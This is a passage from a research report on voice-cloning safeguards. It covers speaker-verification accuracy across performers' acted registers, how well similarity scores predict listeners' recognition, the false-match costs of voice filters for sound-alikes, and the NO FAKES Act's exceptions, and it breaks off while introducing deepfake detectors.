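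OpenSVBench's tests suggest that a model can do very well on interviews and still do poorly on other recordings, though they do not include VoxMovies. The strongest models had error rates of 26–27% when the two recordings came from different genres of Chinese celebrity media. One of them was ReDimNet2, whose close relative had an error rate of 0.35% on interviews in the work by Borodin and colleagues. The strongest models also had error rates of 20–22% on accents and dialects, but those tests include speakers from unfamiliar populations and do not show what happens when one actor changes accent.

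Training changed the genre result. Of the two models with the same design, the one trained on VoxCeleb had an error rate of 29.6%, and the one trained on about 200,000 Chinese speakers had 16.9%. But the second model was much worse on noisy recordings and on ageing. Even within the speaking-style tests, the models ranked rather differently on whispering than on speech raised over noise. A developer who chooses a model by its overall score could easily pick the wrong one for a particular performer.

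### Missing information or missing training

Software may fail to identify a performer who changes register because the change removes information about the speaker from the sound. Or the information might still be there, but a model trained mainly on interviews hasn't learned to use it. Developers can fix the second problem by training on more acted speech, but this won't fix the first because the recording lacks the necessary information.

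The training explanation has good support. The 2015 neural network recognised far more voice actors than the older method did from the same recordings, and training on Chinese films improved results on English-language ones. Kato provides another example, using about 63 hours of published samples from 1,168 Japanese voice actors. Speaker models matched each short segment to the most similar other segment in the collection. A model trained on VoxCeleb chose a segment from the wrong actor 13.3% of the time, compared with 2.7% for a model of the same design trained on Japanese voice actors.

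About a fifth of Kato's actors appeared in the second model's training data, which could have given it an advantage, but its error rate for the others was almost as low, at 2.8%. The model trained on interviews was worse on acted dialogue than on narration, whereas the one trained on voice actors was better on dialogue. The interview-trained model's difficulty with dialogue therefore probably came from its training rather than from the dialogue itself.

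These low error rates depend partly on having a very similar recording to match. When Kato required the correct match to come from a different source file, the error rate rose to 18.6% for the model trained on voice actors and to 38.5% for the interview model. Actors often publish separate samples for different styles, so a different file may differ in style as well as recording. Statistical corrections reduced the two rates to 13.9% and 25.8%.

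Kato also compared the voice actors with professional speakers reading neutrally. The error rate for identifying the voice actors was about 23 times as high. When the comparison group included whispering, falsetto and more varied speech, the ratio fell to about 2.6. A wide vocal range therefore seems to account for much of the difficulty, though differences in how studios prepare their samples could also contribute.

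Kato argues that some of the remaining error is a limit of the embedding, since several better ways of scoring the same embeddings did not remove it. This is a weaker claim than a limit of the human voice, because Kato's results also show that a model with different training can produce better embeddings. Lowering the error rate proves that useful information was present, but failing to lower it is much weaker evidence that none remains, because someone may still find a better method.

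Some registers, however, remove information. A whisper has no vocal-fold vibration, and a half-second scream contains few speech sounds. A performer can also simultaneously change several features that distinguish her from other people, as the three voice teachers did. The software may then have to rely on any small details that survive. Nobody has measured how much information about identity remains in such recordings.

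Further training on film clips can also make a model less accurate on interviews. Brown and colleagues adapted their best model with film clips from 371 people. Its error rate for different films fell from 10.47% to 9.55%, but its error rate on an interview-only test rose from 1.15% to 1.53%. One reason may be that features an actor can change are also useful for telling people apart. A model that learns to ignore pitch because actors vary it will be worse at separating two people who differ mainly in pitch.

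The results suggest that poor training is the main reason models fail to recognise a performer through ordinary acting and changes of style. The evidence is much less clear for whispers, very short sounds and the most extreme voices. A developer should therefore expect better models to recognise more of a performer's range, but not promise that they will eventually recognise all of it.

### Enrolling several registers

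If the main difficulty is matching different registers, a developer should be able to avoid much of it with the current model by storing a template for each register. The whispering results support this, since the average error fell from 20.9% to 15.7% when both recordings were whispers. The evidence from character styles is stronger, with 2.60% error within a style and 25.10% across styles. 覃 and colleagues also plotted the embeddings of VoxMovies speakers and found that each person's interviews and films formed separate groups, with smaller groups among the films.

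A rough calculation shows how much this could help. Suppose a voice actor has ten character voices, enrols eight of them, and users clone all ten equally often. If the software missed 2.6% of the clones of enrolled voices and 25.1% of the others, it would miss about 7% overall:

0.8 × 2.6% + 0.2 × 25.1% ≈ 7.1%

With only one of the performer's voices enrolled, the filter would miss about 23%. The real figures would differ because the two error rates come from different thresholds, and clones may not score like genuine recordings. A filter with one fixed threshold would probably miss more of the voices she had not enrolled.

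Kato tried something similar and found almost no benefit. The model trained on voice actors linked 67.5% of clones from one speech generator to the right person with a score above the threshold, both with one averaged template per actor and with the best match among eight. This may be weak evidence about new registers, because the clips that Kato used to make the clones overlapped with those in the averaged templates. The test also raised a separate problem, that synthetic speech can score differently from real speech in the same voice.

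Multiple templates cannot cover every combination of changes. The voice teachers produced 27 voices from just three settings for each of three qualities. Five settings would give 125, not counting accents, whispers or emotions. Templates also cannot include a voice that an actor has yet to invent, which is the case the 2015 benchmark tested most directly. Even after learning from several of an actor's characters, the better system failed to identify the actor in more than a third of the utterances by new characters.

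A developer could estimate this risk for each performer before promising anything. For Hathaway, it could build templates from her interviews and four of her five films, test them on the fifth, and repeat this with each film left out in turn. The filter would do well on a performer whose roles sound alike. For someone with a wider range, the test would show roughly how often the filter fails on a new role at the same fixed threshold used for customers, and which registers to record next. Hathaway's next role could still be further from the enrolled ones than any role in the test.

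## Do speaker models and human listeners agree on whose voice it is?

A cloning service that adopts the recognition test needs software to predict listeners' judgments. Developers train speaker verification software on labels of who is speaking in each recording, not on listeners' judgments. Its scores might still track those judgments. Researchers have recently tested this on a large scale, though mostly with ordinary speech.

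### What listeners said in VIPBench

Tang and Groh built VIPBench from interviews and podcasts with 100 American public figures. They divided the speakers into groups of five who shared a gender, a broad accent group and an age bracket, and they compared different speakers only within a group. Telling the speakers apart was therefore harder than telling a young woman from an old man. In each trial, a listener heard a fixed recording of one speaker and then a second recording, and answered whether one person spoke in both. The 1,290 listeners gave 124,876 judgments on 9,800 pairs:

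| Second recording | Pairs | Judged "same" |
|---|---|---|
| Another part of the same recording | 100 | 91% |
| The same speaker on another occasion | 400 | 69% |
| A clone of the same speaker | 400 | 59% |
| A different speaker | 400 | 26% |
| A clone of a different speaker | 400 | 27% |
| A blend of two speakers' clones | 8,100 | 38% |

A commercial generator, Cartesia Sonic 3, made all the clones. A pilot study, *Intonation Perception in Real and Synthetic Speech across Varying Familiarity Levels* (2026), found a similar gap between natural and synthetic recordings. Its listeners were right about the speakers in 92% of pairs of natural recordings and 85% of pairs that included a synthetic one.

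Some clones were much more convincing than others. Most listeners answered "different" for 26% of the same-speaker clones, and the vote was tied for another 16%. A panel deciding by majority would therefore have judged about 58% of these clones to be the person copied.

Verification software accepts far more of the clones than listeners do. The four most accurate models in VIPBench had equal error rates of 3.0–4.6% on pairs that included a clone. At the thresholds where those rates occur, each model would treat at least 95% of the clones as the person copied. A filter set at those thresholds would block many clones that listeners would not recognise. This may suit a cautious developer, but a score above the threshold is weak evidence that the public would take the clone for the performer.

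Recognition rose gradually as the first speaker's voice made up more of the blend. The share of "same" responses was 24% when that voice made up no more than a tenth of the blend, 37% for roughly equal blends, and 50% when it made up more than nine tenths. There was no obvious point at which a blended voice became that person's, so a developer who blends licensed voices would have to choose a cutoff.

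### How much of this a score can predict

Tang and Groh tested how well similarity scores from eleven speech models predicted the share of listeners who said "same" for each pair. Even a perfect model would miss some of the variation in these shares, because pairs with clones or blends had about ten judgments each. If six of ten listeners said "same", another ten might easily have split five to five.

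To estimate how much of the variation came from chance, Tang and Groh repeatedly divided the listeners into two random halves and compared the shares from each half. A standard formula corrects the correlation *r* between the halves for the smaller number of listeners in each:

reliability = 2*r* / (1 + *r*)

The result was 0.705, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.54 between the halves. About 70% of the variation was therefore consistent enough to predict, and this limit is called the noise ceiling. The best model, an open-source program called resemblyzer, explained 43% of all the variation, or 61% of the predictable part:

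0.430 / 0.705 ≈ 0.61

The other five models trained on speaker labels reached 51–59% of the ceiling, while four models trained on speech without speaker labels reached 30–37%.

For yes-or-no judgments, resemblyzer with a suitable threshold agreed with the majority of listeners on 79% of pairs, while the average listener agreed with the other listeners on 73%. For interview speech, a company may therefore do better to use the software than to ask one employee.

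The 61% covers every kind of pair, but developers often need to know whether people will recognise a particular clone of a particular performer. Among same-speaker clones alone, resemblyzer's scores had a correlation of 0.51 with listeners' responses. They explained 26% of the variation, or about 45% of the predictable part, compared with about 35% for ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used verification model. Both models' scores therefore missed more than half of the predictable differences in how recognisable the clones were.

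A developer would also need to convert a score into the share of listeners expected to hear the same speaker. Tang and Groh fitted a straight line to the 900 pairs of real recordings and then applied it to synthetic speech, where every model's predictions got worse. For resemblyzer, the line explained 30% of the variation in responses to synthetic speech, compared with 38% for a line fitted to the synthetic speech itself. For x-vector, another model trained on speaker labels, the figures were 14% and 31%.

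With resemblyzer, an increase of 0.1 in similarity went with a rise of about 25 percentage points in "same" responses for real recordings but only about 19 for synthetic ones. A developer who calibrated a blocklist on real speech would therefore overestimate how many people would recognise a high-scoring clone. Blends made up 91% of the synthetic pairs, however, so the result is limited evidence about ordinary clones. A follow-up with a different generator and no blends found a difference in the same direction for the models trained on speaker labels, but its ten speakers were too few to rule out chance. A sensible precaution is to calibrate on listeners' judgments of speech from the developer's own system.

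### Better verification does not mean better agreement

Of the six models trained on speaker labels, Resemblyzer was the least accurate at identifying who had really spoken. Its equal error rate on real recordings was 12%, compared with less than 2% for the four best models, but it predicted listeners' responses at least as well as those four did.

In general, speaker models with lower error rates do not seem to agree more closely with listeners about how similar two voices sound. *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained speaker models in 35 ways, combining five model set-ups with seven training objectives. It compared the models' scores with listeners' ratings of how similar the voices sounded in 16,905 pairs of different speakers. The rank correlation between a model's error rate and its agreement with listeners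 was 0.07, which is close to no relationship.

The training objective made a large difference to how well models agreed with listeners. Some objectives train a network to sort recordings into thousands of known speakers, with a clear margin between speakers. Others train it to place a recording close to the average of the same speaker's other recordings. Switching one network from the first kind to the second raised its rank correlation with listeners from 0.11 to 0.41, while its error rate stayed at 1.47%.

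Chen and colleagues explain the difference by how many independent directions a model uses to spread speakers out. They measure this with

*d* = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₖ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₖ²)

where each λ is the amount of variation between speakers along one direction. If speakers vary equally in three directions, *d* is 3. If the variation is 4, 1 and 1, *d* is 36/18, or 2, because one direction dominates. Models with a lower *d* agreed much better with listeners, with a rank correlation of −0.95. A plausible reason is that people judge similarity by a few broad qualities, while a verifier can use any small detail that separates two speakers.

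Limiting one model to three numbers per voice raised its agreement with listeners from 0.08 to 0.74. But models this small had error rates of 13–37%, far too high for checking that a consent recording and a training recording came from the same person. A company may need one model to establish who spoke and another to predict whose voice listeners will think they hear.

The speaker information inside a cloning model cannot easily replace either. *Do speech foundation models perceive speaker similarity as humans do?* (Kishi, Yagi and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 speech and audio models with people's similarity ratings and found only partial agreement. Qwen3-TTS was among those with relatively poor agreement. As in Chen and colleagues' study, the ratings compared different speakers, so the results apply more to sound-alikes than to one performer's many registers.

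### Pitch, timbre and missing rhythm

Part of the disagreement may come from what speaker embeddings leave out. *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis* (Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues, 2025) tests whether measurable features of speech can be predicted from the embeddings of seven widely used models. If a simple statistical model can recover someone's average pitch from the embedding, the embedding contains that information.

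Average pitch and several measures of voice quality, such as breathiness and brightness, were fairly easy to recover from the embeddings, but speaking rate, the length of voiced and unvoiced stretches, and variation in pitch and loudness were not. A more flexible statistical method gave similar results, so the failure probably isn't due to the simplicity of the first method. The older x-vector embeddings contained more information about timing and variation than newer embeddings that verify speakers more accurately.

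This is a serious weakness when a claim rests on cadence, as David Greene's partly does. A synthetic host could copy a broadcaster's pauses and rhythm in a somewhat different timbre, and a speaker model might give it a low similarity score even if regular listeners immediately thought of the broadcaster. The low score would show that the timbre and pitch differed, but it would be weak evidence against the resemblance Greene alleges.

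Carbonneau and colleagues propose a separate measure of rhythm. Their software divides speech into short units, groups these into broad types such as vowel-like sounds and silences, and records how long each unit lasts. It then calculates how far one speaker's durations would have to shift to match another's. The average distance was 2.2 between two sets of recordings from one speaker and 18.4 between speakers with nearly the same speaking rate. Silences accounted for about 65% of that second distance, so pauses may be especially useful for telling speakers apart. But the test used people reading sentences neutrally, and an actor can change her pauses from one role to the next.

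The embeddings also picked up differences unrelated to identity. Carbonneau and colleagues split each speaker's recordings into two groups and measured how well the models could tell the groups apart. Both groups came from the same person, so the error rate should have been 50%, the same as guessing. When they put the shorter recordings in one group and the longer ones in the other, the error rates fell to 30–39%, which means the models partly treated a difference in length as a difference in speaker.

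Changing the balance of treble and bass had a much larger effect on resemblyzer. Its error rate was 7% after one such filter and 1% after the opposite filter, so it scored the filtered speech almost as if it came from someone else. Carbonneau and colleagues note that these filters do not change whose voice people hear. A user may thus be able to use a tone control to fool the model that best predicted listeners' judgments in VIPBench. Matching the tonal balance of the two recordings before comparing them brought the rate back to 50%. A developer could easily add that step.

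### Fans and strangers

Listeners disagree with each other as well as with software, and their judgments depend heavily on how well they know the voice. Lavan, Burston and Garrido (2019), in *How many voices did you hear?*, gave people 30 clips of about three seconds each from the television drama *Orange Is the New Black*. Two characters spoke 15 clips each, all from different scenes. Listeners had to sort the clips into one group per speaker, without knowing how many speakers there were. Of the 138 people in the analysis, 68 had watched more than one season and 70 had never seen the show.

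Viewers typically sorted the clips into three groups, one more than the truth. People who did not know the show typically heard four, seven or nine speakers, depending on which two characters they had. The table shows how often the median listener put two clips of one character together:

| Characters in the set | Viewers | Non-viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Nicky and Alex | 88% | 64% |
| Piper and Alex | 93% | 46% |
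| Piper and Nicky | 81% | 18% |

Viewers and non-viewers both rarely grouped clips of different characters together. Non-viewers were therefore good at telling two people apart, but they were poor at recognizing the same person across clips. Every clip was genuine, and each actress was playing a single role. Even so, for the last pair of characters, a majority vote on whether two clips of the same character came from one person would usually be yes among viewers and no among non-viewers.

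Listeners who don't know the speakers do not always tell them apart so well. In *Sorting through the impact of familiarity when processing vocal identity*, which used three speakers reading from a script, unfamiliar listeners also mixed the speakers up more often than familiar listeners did.

A later experiment used more extreme acting. Lavan, Kreitewolf and colleagues (2021), in *Familiarity and task context shape the use of acoustic information*, played pairs of clips of two characters from *Breaking Bad*, Walter White and Hank Schrader, to 121 people. Some heard calm conversation, and others heard expressive speech that included shouting and growling. They answered whether one person had spoken both clips:

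| Clips | Listeners | "Same" when one man spoke | "Same" when two men spoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Viewers | 72.5% | 10.1% |
| Calm | Non-viewers | 57.0% | 19.4% |
| Expressive | Viewers | 69.4% | 26.4% |
| Expressive | Non-viewers | 52.4% | 33.7% |

Expressive speech reduced correct matches by only three to five points but raised false matches by 14 to 16. These results come from only two actors, so they may not hold generally, and missed matches were still the more common error in both groups. If the pattern does hold, a developer who plays a shouted clone to a panel should also play recordings of other actors shouting, to see how often the panel mistakes them for the performer.

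Lavan and colleagues also measured how similar the two clips' sound spectra were. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity multiplied the odds of a "same" response by 1.72 for calm clips but only 1.28 for expressive ones, and this held about equally for viewers and non-viewers. Speaker embeddings are more sophisticated and might do better, but the result is a reason to expect them to predict listeners' responses less well outside ordinary conversation, including in acted speech.

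Most judgments in VIPBench come from listeners who were unfamiliar with the speaker. After each pair, listeners could pick the first speaker's name from four options or answer "I don't know", and in 78% of judgments they did not pick the right name. The remaining 22% must include some lucky guesses. The models ranked in the same order when Tang and Groh used only the unfamiliar judgments. Resemblyzer's correlation with listeners was 0.63 for unfamiliar judgments and 0.56 for familiar ones. The familiar figure may simply be noisier, because it covers fewer than half of the pairs and many of those have few judgments.

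These figures measure how well the models fit each group, not how often fans and strangers said "same". Tang and Groh released every judgment with a familiarity mark, so other researchers could compare the two groups' answers, at least for interview speech. Until someone does, a score calibrated on VIPBench mainly predicts what strangers would say. The *Waits* instruction concerned people familiar with the singer's voice, so the score is a poor match for that test, though it may be closer to the ordinary consumers in his trademark claim.

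### Recognising a voice from memory

Someone who hears a voice in a radio commercial has no second recording to compare it with. *The Curious Case of Impersonators and Singers* (Stevenage, Singh and Dixey, 2023) tested how much this matters with 54 students, 12 celebrities whom all the students knew, and professional impersonators. When students compared a celebrity's clip with an impersonator's, most mistook two of the 12 impersonations for the celebrity. When they heard a single clip and had to say whether it was the named celebrity, most accepted four of the 12.

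VIPBench's paired comparisons may therefore understate how many people would take a clone for the performer in an advertisement. But the question put to the students included a name, which a commercial might not. The impersonators also talked about subjects associated with their targets, which may have made them more convincing.

The impersonators' measured voices were often not especially close to those of their targets. Stevenage and colleagues compared features such as pitch, hoarseness and one resonance of the vocal tract. The impersonator was closer to the celebrity than another speaker of the same sex and similar age and accent was for only five of the 12 targets. Some impersonators exaggerated a feature instead of copying it, and memory may exaggerate voices similarly. The measurements did not cover timing or emphasis, which could have helped make the impersonations convincing.

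Singing is difficult for listeners as well as for software. Stevenage and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people judged whether a spoken clip and a sung one came from the same stranger. Listeners were right 61.5% of the time when the singing had words and 54.5% when it had only vowel sounds, where guessing would give 50%. In Stevenage and colleagues' own test, 40 students found it harder to match singing with speech than speech with speech, particularly when they didn't know the singer. Knowing the voice is not always enough. Lavan, Burston and Garrido cite a study in which listeners could not accurately recognise people they knew speaking in falsetto.

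### The missing listening study

The main gap is that VIPBench, which compares listeners with speaker models on the same clips, contains only conversational speech. The experiments on acting, impersonation and singing did not test speaker models. So nobody can yet say whether a similarity score predicts if fans would recognize a singing clone of Anne Hathaway as her.

A study could fill this gap at a manageable cost. Researchers could recruit 20 performers and record each in six registers: interview speech, two character voices, singing, shouting and whispering. All performers would use the same microphones and neutral words. For each register, the researchers would prepare a genuine clip and a clone of the performer, plus a genuine clip and a clone of another performer using a similar voice, for a total of 480 clips.

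Three groups of listeners would hear the clips: people who know the performer from several roles, people who know only one role, and strangers. Each listener would first hear a clip alone and say who was speaking, without a list of names. The researchers would record performer names and character names separately, because a listener may know the cartoon villain but not the actor. The listener would then compare the clip with an interview of the performer, a task that strangers can also do.

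VIPBench's results suggest having about 40 listeners from each group judge each clip. The reliability of its listeners' judgments was 0.87 for real recordings of one speaker, with about 40 judgments per pair, and 0.58 for clones, with about ten. A study with 40 listeners per group would need 57,600 listening trials, fewer than half as many as in VIPBench, and about 960 people if each heard 60 clips. Finding enough fans of each performer would probably be harder than paying for the trials.

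The researchers would then calibrate a speaker model on listeners' answers about the interview clips, real and cloned, and use it to predict their answers for each of the other registers. If the predictions for singing came within a few percentage points of fans' answers, a developer could reasonably use the model's score instead of a listener panel for songs. If the model predicted that 20% of fans would recognise a sung clone but 70% named the performer, a filter built on it would release the kind of imitation for which Tom Waits won damages.

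## How wide protection affects people who sound alike

A filter can also fail by blocking people who merely sound like a performer, and this becomes more likely as the definition of her voice widens. Each template covers every possible voice that scores above the threshold against it. In the earlier invented example, with three-number embeddings and a threshold of 0.75, the actor's interview template covers 12.5% of all possible directions. Adding the character template raises the total to about 22%, which is less than double because the two templates cover some of the same directions.

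Real embeddings have many more numbers, so one template covers a far smaller share of the space. But the registers furthest from a performer's other voices most need their own templates, and those templates overlap least with the regions already covered. Fully protecting a versatile performer therefore takes up more of the space than protecting someone who always sounds the same.

### How false matches add up

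Suppose a service compares each new voice with *K* templates for each of *N* protected people, and each comparison wrongly matches a stranger with probability *f*. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − *f*)^(*NK*)

With 1,000 protected people, this gives:

| False-match rate per comparison | Templates per person | Chance of at least one false match |
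|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 99% |
| One in a million | 1 | 0.1% |
| One in a million | 5 | 0.5% |

To keep the chance at 1% with five templates each, the developer would need a threshold high enough to give a rate of about one in 500,000.

Real comparisons are not independent, because one performer's templates resemble each other and many performers sound alike. A stranger who matches one template is therefore more likely to match another. If each performer's five templates always matched the same strangers, a new voice's chance of at least one false match would stay at 63% at a rate of 0.1%. The average number of false matches per new voice would still be five, but they would be concentrated among fewer people.

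For example, suppose a tenth of users have voices of a common type, with a false-match rate of 0.91%, and everyone else has a rate of 0.01%. The average is still 0.1%. With one template per performer, the filter now blocks about 19% of users instead of 63%, and with five it blocks about 45% instead of 99%. In both cases it blocks almost everyone in the tenth with common voices, and a different clip probably won't help them.

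Sholokhov, Kinnunen and colleagues (2020), in *Extrapolating False Alarm Rates in Automatic Speaker Verification*, give some idea of how far real voices depart from independence. Using an older speaker model and celebrity interviews, they looked for the stranger whose recordings scored closest to each target speaker's. They had enough data for groups of up to 1,000 strangers and used a statistical model to estimate results for larger groups. At a threshold that accepted about 1% of random strangers, they estimated that the closest of 100,000 would pass about half the time. If every comparison were independent, at least one of the 100,000 would almost certainly pass. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the estimate covers only the closest stranger and someone else in the group might also pass.

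Extrapolations like this are uncertain. The same group's earlier *Voice Biometrics Security* (2019) predicted false-match rates of up to 98% for the closest of 100,000 strangers, but the 2020 study found that the earlier model substantially overestimated these rates. The 2019 paper also describes an experiment in which people used software to find which of more than 7,000 celebrities they sounded most like, then tried to pass as them. None succeeded, even when they mimicked the celebrities. Any one person's chance of passing for a celebrity may therefore be small with a strict threshold.

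Even a small chance of blocking an innocent user can produce many mistaken refusals on a large service. Suppose users submit a million voices, of which 1,000 are clones of protected performers, and the filter catches 900 of the clones. If it also blocks 0.5% of the other voices, as in the last row of the table, it will stop about 5,000 innocent users. Only about 15% of the blocked voices would be clones of protected performers.

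### Who bears the cost

Documented cases of filters refusing people who sound like a star are hard to find, partly because customers have little reason to publicise a refusal. The best-known sound-alike case, about the actress behind OpenAI's Sky voice, did not involve a filter. A voice actor who sells her own clone could also lose work on any service that compared it with a long list of stars' voices.

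A similarity filter and a listener test would probably burden different people. Stevenage and colleagues found that impersonators' measured voices are often not close to their targets'. A listener test may therefore affect impressionists and tribute singers most, while a similarity filter may more often stop people who naturally sound like a performer. These could include relatives, who may share her accent and some of her anatomy.

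A refusal can be especially hard on someone who has lost the ability to speak. They may want a synthetic voice made from old recordings so that they can talk to their family in something like their own voice. If the filter wrongly matches those recordings to a performer, they can't prove whose voice it is by reading a sentence aloud. If an actor loses her voice to illness, the template that protects her could stop her from using her own recordings, because it would correctly match them to her.

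Licensing could also keep performers from using their own voices. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), in the version the Judiciary Committee sent to the full Senate, would let a performer license the right to her voice exclusively, making the licensee a "right holder" too. She might then need the licensee's permission to publish a clone of herself. *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News* (Mullin, 2026), a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, quotes a coalition's warning that a background actor could lose control this way by signing a release on set.

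The bill does limit this risk. A licence from a living adult can last no more than ten years and must describe the intended uses in reasonably specific terms, although these limits do not apply to licences under union agreements that cover digital replicas. The committee's version also forbids involuntary transfers of likeness rights during a person's lifetime, which a critic quoted by S&P Global feared could happen in bankruptcy or debt collection.

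### The argument over width

An argument for narrow protection is that nobody chooses the voice they are born with. If a narrator sounds like a film star, a wide rule favours whichever of them became famous first, even though the narrator may have been working for longer and her voice is just as much her own.

Narrow protection also restricts less speech. A satirical recording of a politician usually works only if the audience recognises the politician, so a rule based on recognition would catch successful parodies more often than failed ones. A filter can't solve this by measuring resemblance more accurately, because the parodist intends the resemblance.

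The best argument for wide protection is that a company shouldn't be able to escape a rule by choosing someone who sounds like the protected performer, the way Frito-Lay's agency chose a singer who could imitate Waits. Speaker models make such a person easier to find. Sholokhov and colleagues studied a method that searches a large population for the voice closest to a target. A company that wanted a cheap substitute for a star could search a catalogue of licensed speakers in the same way, pay the closest match and truthfully say that she had consented.

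These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the first is mainly about chance resemblance and the second is about resemblance that someone selected. But a narrator who happens to sound like a star and one a company picked for sounding like that star could produce identical audio.

### Exceptions in the NO FAKES Act

The committee's bill deals with parody and similar speech through exceptions based on use. A person or company is not liable for an unauthorised digital replica in these cases:

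- The replica is the subject of a genuine news, public affairs or sports report, or is materially relevant to it.
- The replica portrays the person as themselves in a documentary, historical or biographical work. Some fictionalisation is allowed, but the work must not give the false impression that the person really took part. There is a further restriction on replicas in music that accompanies a film.
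- The use is genuine commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire or parody, consistent with the public interest.
- The use is fleeting or negligible.
- The replica appears in an advertisement for one of these uses and is relevant to the work advertised.

None of the exceptions covers sexually explicit material. Tribute acts have no exception of their own, but a tribute singer on stage doesn't need one because the bill covers only computer-generated replicas. But if she makes a voice clone of her imitation and releases songs with it, she may have to show that they count as commentary or parody. Labelling the songs as AI-generated or unauthorised would not be a defence.

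The committee added a separate limit on liability for chance resemblance. It applies when the resemblance is "purely coincidental" and the person either has not achieved public recognition or has a voice without commercial value. This protects a developer whose preset voice happens to sound like an unknown teacher, but not one whose preset voice happens to sound like a star with a valuable voice.

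The developer would still have some protection in that case, because a company is liable only if it knows, or deliberately avoids knowing, that it is distributing an unauthorised replica. A company that is not an online service can also avoid liability by removing the replica as soon as feasible once it knows. If a star complained, the easiest response would often be to withdraw the voice. That would protect the company, but the sound-alike would lose that work.

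The bill does not require cloning services to run a voice filter. It makes providers liable for tools that are primarily designed to copy specifically identified people without permission, have little other commercial use, or are marketed for that purpose. A general cloning service is not liable merely because a user makes a replica with it. Some platforms must also remove later uploads, but only those that match the digital fingerprint of a particular piece of material, so they do not have to search for similar voices.

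Lawful speech is more at risk from takedown notices. EFF argues that platforms will remove material before checking whether it is lawful, because the bill does not protect them if they wrongly decide that something is satire. It cites penalties of up to $750,000 per work. In the committee's version, that maximum applies to platforms that have not made a good-faith effort to meet their obligations, and the penalty for platforms that have is $25,000. Even $25,000 could be enough to persuade a platform to remove a parody. If it saw a 2% chance of losing, leaving the parody up would carry an expected penalty of $500, before legal fees, and most clips probably earn it much less.

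The person who posted the parody can object, which earlier drafts did not allow, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. But the objection needs a signature witnessed by a notary, a statement under penalty of perjury and consent to be sued in federal court. The platform must then wait at least 14 days before restoring the material, by which time a joke about current news may be out of date, and it can choose not to restore it. To discourage bad complaints, the bill sets a penalty of at least $25,000 for complainants who knowingly misrepresent that a clip falls outside the exceptions or fail to consider the exceptions in good faith.

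Senators raised free-speech concerns at the June 2026 markup, the meeting at which the committee amended and approved the bill. Roll Call reports that Mike Lee worried that it could "inadvertently chill free speech", and that Ted Cruz, Eric Schmitt and Alex Padilla also had concerns. Padilla thought the new version was better but wanted the obligations on video game developers, streaming services and others tailored more carefully. Donaldson (2026) notes in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* that the senators with concerns agreed to keep working with the sponsors. But on 30 September, Cruz alone blocked Marsha Blackburn's deepfake bill, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

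### Intent, names and context

If clips from a performer and a sound-alike are practically indistinguishable, a developer needs evidence from outside the audio to tell them apart. Changing the model does not avoid this problem. Kim and colleagues divide all speakers into those whose voices the model must stop copying and those whose voices it must still copy as well as before. A sound-alike who has not opted out belongs to the second group, so training cannot satisfy both requirements if the model cannot distinguish her clip from the performer's.

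When a clip matches a template, the most useful extra evidence is probably a live recording of the user, like those that services already use to check consent. A natural sound-alike should usually pass this check, and someone who has uploaded a film clip should usually fail. If 95% of the 5,000 innocent users in the earlier example passed, along with 2% of the 900 who are cloning performers, the service would block about 250 innocent users and 880 clones. Clones would then make up 78% of blocked voices, up from 15%. People who can't speak would need to provide other evidence, such as a relative's statement or dated home recordings.

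Impressionists would also pass a live check, so the service would need evidence of intent to identify those hired to replace a star. Casting instructions can provide it, as they did for Midler's backup singer. So could the records of a voice search in which a company ranked its licensed speakers by how closely they resembled one actress. But intent to imitate is not enough to show that a use is wrong, because satirists have the same intent. Someone who runs a downloaded model privately can also hide that intent easily.

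Use of a name is easier to check but can mislead. A request for a star's voice by name is good evidence that the user wants an imitation. The absence of a name shows very little, since Lovo allegedly sold clones of two actors' voices under invented names. Honest tribute singers and parodists also often name the person they imitate so that nobody is deceived.

Taken together, the different kinds of evidence could separate many cases that sound the same:

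| Case | Live voice check | Evidence of intent | Intended use | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A narrator clones her own voice, which resembles a star's | Passes | None | Audiobooks | Allow |
| A user uploads a star's interview without permission | Fails | Often a name in the request | Unknown | Refuse |
| An impressionist clones his impression | Passes | Names the politician | Satire | Allow |
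| An impressionist clones her impression after the star turns down the job | Passes | Casting instructions | Advertisement | Refuse |
| A patient uploads recordings made before an illness | Cannot take it | Family or medical records | Conversation | Allow after review |

The satirist and the advertiser's impressionist differ mainly in how they use the clone. A cloning service might ask users about their plans, but it can't check the answer when it generates the speech, and a user could later put a sentence made for a comedy sketch into an advertisement. For impressionists who pass the live check, a developer may have to allow the clone and act on complaints once people can see how it was used.

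## What cloning-detection benchmarks can and cannot show

When a performer complains about a clip, a platform may run it through a deepfake detector, which estimates whether a machine made the audio. The platform also needs to know whose voice the clip imitates and whether that person agreed to it. People often merge these questions, but the answers can differ:

| Recording | Synthetic? | Performer's voice? | Authorised? |
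|---|---|---|---|
| A licensed clone of the performer reads an audiobook | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A user clones her interview without permission | Yes | Yes | No |
| A hired singer imitates her in an advertisement | No | Sounds like it | No |
| A stock voice reads a recipe | Yes | No | Not needed |
| She plays a cartoon villain | No | Yes | Yes |

A perfect detector would flag the audiobook, the cloned interview voice and the recipe alike. It would not flag the advertisement, which resembles the one Bette Midler sued over, because a human sang it.

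Most benchmarks test only whether software can tell real speech from synthetic speech. Tang and Groh list seven deepfake datasets that work this way. A few projects, including Tang and Groh's VIPBench and the older Voice Conversion Challenges, have tested whose voice people hear. The 2020 challenge collected 29,760 listener ratings, but of only eight speakers. Nobody can tell by listening whether a clone is permitted, since the same recording can be licensed one day and unlicensed the next, when the contract ends.

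### How detectors are trained and scored

Developers train a detector on clips labeled as real or synthetic. Many of the strongest systems start with a large speech model trained on ordinary recordings and add a smaller network that turns its output into a score. Training raises the scores of real clips and lowers those of synthetic ones.

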